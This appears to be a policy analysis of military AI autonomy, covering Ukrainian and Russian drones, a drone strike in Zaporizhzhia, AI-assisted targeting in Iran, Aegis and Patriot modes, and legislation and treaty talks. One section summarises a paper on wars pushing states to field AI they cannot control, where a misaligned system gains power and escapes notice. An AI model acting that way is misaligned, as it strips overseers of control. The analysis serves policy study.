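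Pentagon officials have written that adversaries' advances may require full autonomy. They may have classified evidence for this, but the public can't check it. A Chinese official reading the April doctrine could quote a published report that the United States is considering completely autonomous systems. That may be a better documented reason for China to delegate than any the United States has published for delegating in response to China.

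### Other reasons for the same choices

States may be buying drones and loosening rules for reasons that have little to do with the length of a war.

Low cost explains much of the buying of unmanned weapons. A government that can get a useful weapon for the price of a car will want it whether it expects to fight for two weeks or two years. But most unmanned weapons today have a human operator, so buying them doesn't require delegating decisions to AI. Cost favours delegation only when the operators are the main expense.

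Ukraine's experience probably explains the new command better than any theory about Taiwan. Scharre thinks militaries are conservative about new methods because they can't know what works until they fight, and wars fought by others can partly show them. The "adaptation" in West and Strasiser's memo resembles Ukraine's constant changes to its weapons. But pilots still steer most of Ukraine's drones, so a government that only copied Ukraine would buy many drones and train many pilots.

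Companies stand to benefit from talk of an AI race. In April, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was asked about the attitude that "if we don't build it, they will", and Common Dreams warns that firms may take risks for profit or out of fear of being left behind. OpenAI rewrote a policy against military use so that it could accept national security work. Lawfare notes that politicians and companies also invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation of AI at home, an argument unrelated to how a war would be fought. Companies did not all push in the same direction, though, and Anthropic gave up a large contract to keep its limits.

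Politics inside the Pentagon helps explain why a modest headquarters in April became a four-star command by September. The services had scattered their drone projects, and a new organisation with its own powers can take money and people from them. It also needs an important mission, and fighting faster than people can is an impressive one. Existing services can also use politics to slow change, and Scharre recalls that the cavalry was not enthusiastic about tanks.

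Scharre doubted in 2021 that military AI was an arms race, because spending on it was about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scholars usually reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10 percent a year on one definition. His figures are old, and the administration has proposed a budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about double the 2020 total. Only a small part of that will pay for AI, but total spending is no longer good evidence that nothing unusual is happening.

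Of these explanations, only the fear of a fast war gives much reason to let machines choose targets rather than just buy more machines. That fear is visible in the April doctrine and perhaps in the quarrel with Anthropic, but it is harder to see in what the Pentagon has fielded. If a government expected to lose a war over Taiwan within three weeks unless its drones could act alone, it would put the drones on the island before designing the headquarters. Replicator fell far short of its target, and the new command does not yet have a commander.

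## What happens to human control during a long war?

A state that keeps people in control and survives the first weeks of a war will have to decide again, after months of losses, whether to delegate military decisions to AI. By then it will have fewer trained people and more reason to be afraid, but it will also know much more about which machines work. Russia and Ukraine have been in this position for almost five years.

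### Fewer operators, more drones

An army that can't stop enemy drones will try to kill their operators. Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Before he became Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov told the agency that he wanted an operator to be able to fly a battlefield drone from any city in the country. He wanted autonomy to follow, but conceded that full autonomy might be years away.

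In April 2026 defence minister Fedorov announced that Ukrainian crews were shooting down aerial targets from hundreds of kilometres away (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*). An army that loses crews near the front can therefore move them back before it has to replace them with software. Taiwan would find this harder because it has no distant rear area, and crews working from abroad would depend on cable and satellite links that China would try to cut.

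A shortage of pilots doesn't have to lead to machines choosing targets. Terminal guidance already lets the same pilots hit more targets while still choosing each one. According to The Decoder's summary of a CSIS report, soldiers can learn to use autonomous systems in 30 minutes to a day. The pressure to delegate returns if factories build more drones than even these pilots can fly, or if attacks arrive faster than people can approve the response.

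*Ghost in the Machine*, an article on unmanned war in the Texas National Security Review, argues that fear has overridden moral restraint throughout history, particularly when a state thought its existence was at stake. One of its examples is the American bombing of Japan. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians from the air. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night. People made that decision, and the article calls it a "puzzling leap of faith" to think that keeping humans in the loop makes war ethical.

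The bombing of Japan is weaker evidence about delegation, though, because it put Japanese civilians at risk, while an unreliable autonomous weapon can also kill the soldiers who launch it.

### What armies learn from mistakes

A long war lets an army see how its machines fail and test the next version for the same fault. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested AI-guided drones on two of their early weaknesses, trouble hitting moving targets and a short lock-on range. Each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The ministry also claimed that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though the starting number was probably small.

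Experience also makes people wary. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expects drones to need operators for years, at least to guide them to the right area. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told a newspaper that humanity was "losing control" of AI in war. He called this a subjective opinion and still praises what drones can do, so distrust doesn't necessarily lead a commander to use fewer of them.

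Armies probably correct some errors much faster than others. A commander will hear the same day about a drone that attacked its own side's trench, but one that killed civilians behind enemy lines may go unreported unless someone has the job of finding out. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. Over months of use, autonomous weapons should therefore become safer for the soldiers who launch them before they become safer for civilians on the other side.

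### Who approves an attack in Ukraine

Ukrainian regulations prohibit fully autonomous killing and require a person to verify the target before a strike, according to the military news site SOFX. How much human control this provides in practice depends on the task.

Both armies now routinely use terminal guidance, which still requires an operator to mark the target, but nobody can call the drone off once its link is gone. Ukraine's ministry says that a person decides to use the technology, which is a weaker assurance than saying that a person has identified each target. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), by the Ukrainian journalist Vasyl Martyshchenko, a user describes the software spotting a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see at all. A pilot who approves a target only the software can see follows the rule that a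 person decides, but relies on the software to identify the target.

Some air defences no longer need a person to approve each interception. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy an incoming drone on its own, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, though people set its rules in advance and supervise it. During a mass attack, waiting for approval each time could let more drones through and lead to more deaths than the occasional mistake would. The target also has nobody on board, although the interceptor could still hit the wrong aircraft.

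Other interceptors keep a person in the loop. In June 2026 Fedorov announced a successful combat trial in the Kharkiv region in which software handled 95 percent of the process, from launch to the destruction of a Russian Shahed attack drone. The operator's remaining task was a single click, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).

Evidence that human approval has been lost is thinnest in the search for targets on the ground. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 test. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two soldiers died. The journal describes the test as a one-off. Its later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near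 Chasiv Yar and still treats it as unconfirmed. The defence ministry would not comment. It is unclear whether the rule on human verification already applied or whether somebody made an exception. According to SOFX, a man named Kokhanovskyy said he "would love to operate without" the restriction.

*Straits Times* columnist Cory Alpert writes in *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) that AI-powered Hornet drones struck Russian supply routes in June "without human intervention". He also writes that Ukrainians had programmed the drones to lock on to targets, which could describe ordinary terminal guidance. The column doesn't make clear who chose the targets.

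Outside these cases, people still make most decisions to attack. The Cipher Brief calls full autonomy rare, and the CSIS report in The Decoder found that Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions at any time. But that can't be true of a drone that has lost its link to its operator.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The clearest case of a machine choosing a ground target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing drones flew to the city, which is 14 km behind the front. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station but had no radio link to them. Software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student.

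Hindustan Times takes this account from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antenna to reach an operator. Two contained a small commercial computer that sells from $249. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the investigators could read the code that specified what the drone was trained to attack. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such a case, but physical evidence is much stronger than a manufacturer's claim. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

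The operators still chose the petrol station, but nobody approved or supervised the drone's choice of object there, which makes this full autonomy. Flying without a link also made the drone immune to radio jamming, which both armies have spent years trying to overcome. It is unknown how often Russia does this, and its rules on the practice are harder to establish than Ukraine's.

### The school in Minab

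In the war with Iran, AI mainly helped people at headquarters decide what to attack. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence, identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude did inside it. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that it did not draw up target lists. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

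Nobody has publicly established that AI played a part in the strike on the girls' school in Minab, where at least 123 children died. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and no available evidence shows that software picked the school. Unnamed officials have alleged only that people relied on the software too much.

The reported errors began long before the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images had shown new walls and separate entrances for almost a decade. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The database still listed the site as military when two Tomahawk missiles hit the school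 on 28 February.

Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

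The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site, according to Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting.

Former officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a different account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They thought the compound was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers had missed the changes. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed the school.

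Both accounts can be true. People could have put the compound on the list, and others could have checked it less carefully because they trusted the software to catch errors. The published reporting doesn't show that this trust made a difference, because with so little time and staff the reviewers might not have looked harder without it.

The findings of the Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike may not appear soon. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been all but complete for months. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could still withhold it for as long as it describes the inquiry as ongoing.

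The strike happened on the first day, so it is better evidence of haste at the start of a war than of the effects of a long one. Afterwards, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, and Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Officials partly blamed the error on too much trust in AI, and it led to more checking, some of it done by AI. These measures may have helped, but in October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers still complained of a "continued pattern of civilian casualties".

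The targets also change as a war goes on. Albergotti writes that the American military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while people study fixed targets for years beforehand. With the original target list for Iran mostly used up, a larger share of later strikes will probably depend on AI and quick human review, even if there are fewer strikes each day.

### Pressure to use AI that nobody can fully control

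The AI weapons used in Ukraine do narrow tasks, and their worst failures are local. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines whether war could also lead governments and armed groups to deploy much more capable AI that they can't reliably control. It covers civil wars, proxy wars and every other kind of war except one between great powers.

They propose three ways this could happen:

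- Time pressure and scarcity could favour AI that is quick to field over AI that is safe, if safety costs speed, capability or autonomy.
- A state worn down by a long war could put AI into intelligence, coordination and decision-making jobs that it no longer has people to do, which would give a misaligned system more information and power.
- The confusion of war, with many AI systems and people interacting, could make it harder to notice that a system was out of control, work out which one was responsible and step in.

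The second effect is closest to the shortage of operators in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues think it is strongest in prolonged conflicts where a state is short of administrators or soldiers. They say it could be much smaller, or even reverse, if AI helps people make decisions and those people keep effective oversight. The first effect depends on how much safety measures reduce performance, and on whether armies care more about speed than about machines that behave predictably. There is some evidence from Ukraine on both sides of that question.

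The paper also examines whether smaller wars make great-power war or catastrophic terrorism more likely, and it expresses more confidence in those links. It calls the link to loss of control "the most speculative of the three" and a priority for further work "rather than a settled finding". It does not put even rough numbers on this link, because doing so would create false precision. All three mechanisms assume that the fighting parties can get highly capable AI.

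That last assumption is easier to make for China and the United States, which already have the most capable models. The rest of the argument may fit them less well, because neither is likely to run out of administrators as a small country in a civil war might, and both could have the resources for more testing. But a government that believed it was losing a great-power war would have as strong a motive to hurry as any other government.

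### Whether the permissions end with the war

The war that has loosened human control over drones the most is still going on, so nobody can yet observe what happens to the looser controls after it ends. Evidence from older cases is mixed.

Before the Second World War, submarines generally had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, under a rule that the United States accepted in 1930 and the other main naval powers accepted by 1936. The United States abandoned the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but did not base his sentence on the violation. The judges cited a British order to sink ships on sight and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that American submarines had fought without restriction in the Pacific from the first day. The rule remained legally in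 force, but navies kept planning submarine campaigns against shipping.

Both sides used poison gas heavily in the First World War, but a 1925 treaty banned its use, and European armies largely kept to the ban on the battlefields of the Second World War. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Gas had also become less useful against soldiers with masks, while submarines had crippled Japan's trade. If usefulness explains why limits on gas held better than limits on submarines, the kinds of autonomy that work best in a long war are the most likely to remain in use after it.

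Emergency powers can last because nobody has to renew them. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The fighting stopped in July 1953, but the emergency continued, and the American government later relied on it for its embargo on Cuba. In 1976 Congress passed a law that ended most of the powers in 1978, 25 years after the armistice. Eisenhower's secret instructions on nuclear weapons also seem to have passed from one president to the next.

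An army's reasons for letting drones choose their own targets could easily outlast the fighting, even though it could switch that ability off as quickly as it switched it on. If a ceasefire left Russia free to rearm, Ukraine would be preparing for another invasion. Many of its drone pilots would go home, and with fewer pilots and a large stock of drones, the army would have a new reason to let the drones find their own targets.

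## What can a state do in peacetime if it cannot know how long a war would last?

A government that keeps people in control of military decisions will lose a war for that reason only if the war is decided before the government can catch up, and only if more autonomous weapons or software would have changed the result. Nobody can know either in advance, but the government still has to choose a policy. It can choose one policy for sea drones and another for software that assigns targets across a fleet.

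| Policy | Cost in peacetime | In a short war | In a long war | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | Accident risk every year, and rivals that may follow | Ready on the first day, if the software works | A head start that the rival has time to copy | Every drone has the same fault, which appears under real jamming |
| Refuse and accept the risk | Very little | May lose a close fight | Can copy what works for others, if its factories survive | The ban collapses under fire, and untested software replaces it |
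| Adjustable autonomy, with human approval as the default | A computer on every drone, and crews who can fight in two ways | Ready within hours, if engineers tested the software beforehand | Can loosen human control and later restore it | Crews use the wrong mode, and rivals assume the worst one |
| Shorten the lead time | Stored parts, testers and spare factory capacity | Little help if the war settles in ten days | Catches up in weeks or months | Parts age, or suit a different enemy |

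Delegating decisions to AI now is the only policy that doesn't rely on someone acting in time. But a state that trusts its drones to find ships will probably train fewer operators to do it, so it may have no replacement if the drones fail.

A state's peacetime refusal to delegate decisions to AI may not last through a war. The US Navy dropped its rule protecting merchant crews within hours of Pearl Harbor. A government that lifted a ban on autonomous targeting in the second week of a war would be using untested software under rules written overnight. Refusal therefore suits decisions that a state would still leave to people while it was losing, such as launching nuclear weapons, but probably not decisions such as sinking landing ships.

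### Aegis and Patriot

The American military has used adjustable autonomy for decades. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The Navy built it to defend against Soviet attacks in which dozens of missiles might arrive at once.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes four settings. In manual mode the crew carries out each step. The next two modes, semi-automatic and "Auto SM", automate more of the work but leave the decision to fire with a person. In the last, "Auto-Special", the ship fires at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it. The captain approves the criteria, which can include a target's speed, height and heading. The criteria can differ by type of target, so the same ship can have a human on the loop against sea-skimming missiles and a human in the loop against aircraft.

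The worst mistake in the history of the Aegis system happened with human approval. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were also fighting small boats, believed a fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing.

The Army's Patriot air defence system offers a simpler choice between two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. The crew at the console sets the mode under orders from its headquarters. Crews have tended to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide.

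In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's data links had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air war. The battery also received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. An operator accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A day later, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

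On 2 April a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre, a commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board wanted operators to be more involved.

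A person had to approve the shot that destroyed the Tornado, whereas the system that shot down the Navy jet could fire unless a person stopped it, so the choice of setting alone would not have saved both aircraft. The mode determines who makes the decision, but the person may have only the computer's label for the target to go on. The loss of the Navy jet is also a warning about changing settings in a hurry, because the commander seems not to have understood what the order would do in the mode the battery was using.

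John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than the Army's routine drills had taught. Adjustable autonomy therefore requires crews who know when the machine is likely to be wrong and who practice enough to do its job themselves. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require regular tests of operators' skill at identifying and attacking targets manually.

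Taiwan could use adjustable autonomy for its sea drones, but it would work on the first day of a war only if engineers had already tested the autonomous mode and crews had practised with it. Operators would approve each attack in peacetime exercises. Commanders could let the drones choose which landing ships to attack when the invasion fleet sailed, then require approval again once the strait filled with rescue ships and ferries.

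### What a rival can see

A rival can count the drones but can't see whether they will need human approval to attack. Taiwan or the United States could promise that a person would approve every attack, but China would still have to plan for that promise ending.

The state in the earlier example will accept fleet-wide targeting software only if going without it carries more than a 2 percent risk of losing. That risk was 1.4 percent against a rival that keeps people in control and 4.2 percent against one that delegates. Suppose the rival has the software and promises to keep it switched off, but the state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival will switch it on in a war. The risk is then about 3.6 percent, so the state delegates. The promise would change its decision only if it thought the chance of the rival switching the software on was below about one in five.

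The promise is weakest in a crisis, when commanders have the most reason to ask for the faster mode and the government has the most reason to agree. The rival knows this, and a rumour that one side had changed its settings would be nearly impossible to check. Adjustable autonomy therefore protects a state from its own accidents in peacetime much better than it reassures a rival.

Arms control has usually depended on things the other side could count, such as missile silos. In a 2013 paper on compliance with an autonomous weapons treaty, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control after an attack. A state would record what the operator saw and did in each attack, keep the record secret, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. If someone questioned the attack, the state could show inspectors the record, and the fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered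 it. This could expose cheating during a long war, but in a three-week war the inspectors would arrive after it was over. The records also couldn't show which mode a drone would use tomorrow.

A state could make its promise more credible by building its drones without the computers needed for autonomy, which inspectors could check by opening a sample. But this would also make the state slower to adapt, because it would need a year or two to add autonomy, whereas a state with the computers already installed might need weeks.

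### Shortening the lead time

The last policy in the table leaves the decision to delegate until war comes and spends money on making it quick to carry out.

Stockpiling parts is the cheapest way to start. Ukraine's more capable guidance kits cost roughly $1,500 each, so 100,000 would cost $150 million, about the price of 50 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles. That is less than 3 percent of the $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons in the Senate's 2027 defence spending bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The kits would age, and Taiwan would have to store them on the island, because a blockade could stop deliveries in the first week. Open designs would also help. If drones from different makers used the same published connection standards, engineers could fit a new camera or computer without each maker's help.

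Data is harder to store in advance. Ukrainian footage would teach a model a lot about tanks and tree lines but little about ferries. A state can instead prepare to collect and use new data, with recorders on every drone, people to label the pictures, and a way to send updated models back to the crews. Testing also needs people. A law passed in 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments where soldiers can train and experiment without affecting live systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill, say the task force also needs to plan how successful experiments will move from the sandbox into use.

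Approvals cause some of the delay. In his September memo on counter-drone weapons, which set the 10-day target for legal reviews, Hegseth also told the services to accept each other's test results and to issue temporary approvals when tests indicate low risk, according to ExecutiveGov. A delivery counts as a success only if operators have the people, permissions and training to use the weapon. A similar memo for attack drones would shorten the lead time considerably, though temporary approvals are riskier for a weapon that hunts ships than for one that shoots down drones.

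Peacetime budgets make such preparations harder. A stopgap funding law running to 11 December generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates above 2026 levels, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine.

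Shorter lead times help most in wars that last between two months and a year. A large share of past wars lasted that long, but a war that began with a landing on Taiwan might not.

### Making the war slower to settle

A state can also prepare to hold out longer, which would make the same lead time less dangerous.

Building up stockpiles is the most direct way for a state to prepare to hold out longer. In the CSIS wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the defenders ran out of their best anti-ship missiles in about a week, and each extra week's supply would keep Chinese ships from unloading safely for another week. Fuel matters more in a blockade. Taiwan generates close to half its electricity from liquefied natural gas and has usually kept only about 11 days' supply, so a power shortage could force its government into a decision long before the military situation did.

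Dispersal makes the opening bombardment less effective. Most of the aircraft the United States lost in that game were parked at a few crowded bases, and China would need more missiles to destroy them if they were spread over more airfields. But scattered units are also harder to command, and a unit that loses contact with its headquarters needs authority to act alone. Iran solved that problem in 2026 by giving junior officers the authority in advance. Dispersal can therefore reduce the pressure to delegate to machines while increasing the pressure to predelegate to people.

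Hardened communications, such as buried cables, spare transmitters and relay aircraft, can keep orders reaching an army after the first strikes. This makes it harder to paralyse the army, which is the aim of China's systems destruction warfare. Hardened communications can also keep operators in contact with their drones, so the drones have less need to choose targets themselves. The state then gains less from autonomy and is less likely to lack it when it is needed.

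If such measures cut the chance of a war too short to adapt in from 0.7 to 0.3, the state in the earlier example would keep people in control even if its rival had already delegated. Nobody knows whether they could change the odds that much, and they are expensive. According to MeriTalk, the Senate bill includes $47.2 billion for munitions and $32 billion for defensive interceptors, many times what it includes for drones.

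Shelters and fuel tanks can deter an attack because a rival can see them, unlike a software setting. They don't threaten anyone, though larger stocks of long-range missiles do. But a longer war would kill more people, and China might rebuild faster than the United States, so holding out helps a state only if it uses the time.

### The rules a Senate panel approved

A government can also bind itself by law, because a law is harder to change in a crisis than a setting is. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Today traces most of the language to a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. A text that Coons published (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Pentagon sort each system by how much human judgment it needs to keep the risks down.

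The committee's draft would require that operators can supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the weapon works against an enemy that adapts, although the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. A central register would collect failures and near misses. The draft also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing targets for one. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

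The rules rely on a loose phrase from Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. Kelly's bill, parts of which the committee also used, would require a way to take manual control of a jammed weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design". Manual control may be impossible for a drone that has lost its only radio link. The bill would also require new tests after any significant software update or change in operating conditions. These tests would catch faults, but in a war they would be needed every week.

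The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50–46 to begin considering it, short of the 60 votes needed. The last action recorded in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another attempt, on 27 July, to bring it up. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. That version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, but it specifies much less of the policy's content than the Senate bill does.

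At the end of November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats then take control of both chambers, and Reed, who helped write the autonomy rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee. So the rules could return in 2027 even if they fail now.

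Such a law would do more to protect Americans from hasty decisions by their own government than to reassure Beijing, because it would contain no promise that a person will approve each attack.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty might do more, because it would bind both sides. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. They wanted to do so within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan,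 according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked the plan.

On 21 November, the conference agreed that government experts would spend two years drawing up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts also have to agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a treaty again in 2028.

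The countries that want a treaty could move the talks from the convention to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In a committee vote there in October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. But the military powers could stay out, as every nuclear-armed state did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a treaty without the United States and China would hardly affect a war over Taiwan.

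The parties also disagree about which weapons a limit would cover. Tan notes that even the American debate has no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed a definition that covers only lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning on their own. That definition would exclude a drone that attacks only landing ships.

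### Would expecting a long war make limits easier?

In principle, a lower chance of a short war should make it easier for states to agree to keep people in control. The state in the earlier example needed to be almost 80 percent sure that its rival would keep its promise. If it thought the chance of a war too short to adapt was 30 percent instead of 70 percent, it would keep people in control even if it were certain that the rival would cheat. It could sign an agreement that nobody can verify, because the rival's violation wouldn't harm it enough to matter. A long war also gives a state time to answer a violation in kind. Fear of retaliation probably helped to keep gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, but in a three-week war there might be no time to retaliate.

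But both sides would have to expect a long war, and each would have to believe that the other did too. China has strong reasons to plan for a quick war, and a government that planned to win in two weeks would have good reason to deny it. A long war also causes shortages of operators, which make autonomy more attractive.

Russia and Ukraine have been fighting for almost five years, and they took opposite positions in Geneva. According to Martyshchenko, Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, while Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine may have wanted to please its European allies, and a state risks little by being open to a treaty that another state is likely to block. Either way, fighting a long war was not enough to make both sides want limits.

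Two rival governments might find it easier to agree on limits that don't depend on a software setting. Naval mines are about the simplest autonomous weapons at sea, and the Hague Convention of 1907 allowed drifting contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A similar rule could require sea drones to disarm after a fixed time or stay within a declared area. A rival could test the timer on a captured drone, and a ship sunk outside the area would be hard to hide. The 1907 rules did not stop mines from sinking many merchant ships in the First World War, so the two governments would still need reasons to comply. They might have one, since both would want their ships to be safe from drones that nobody could call back.
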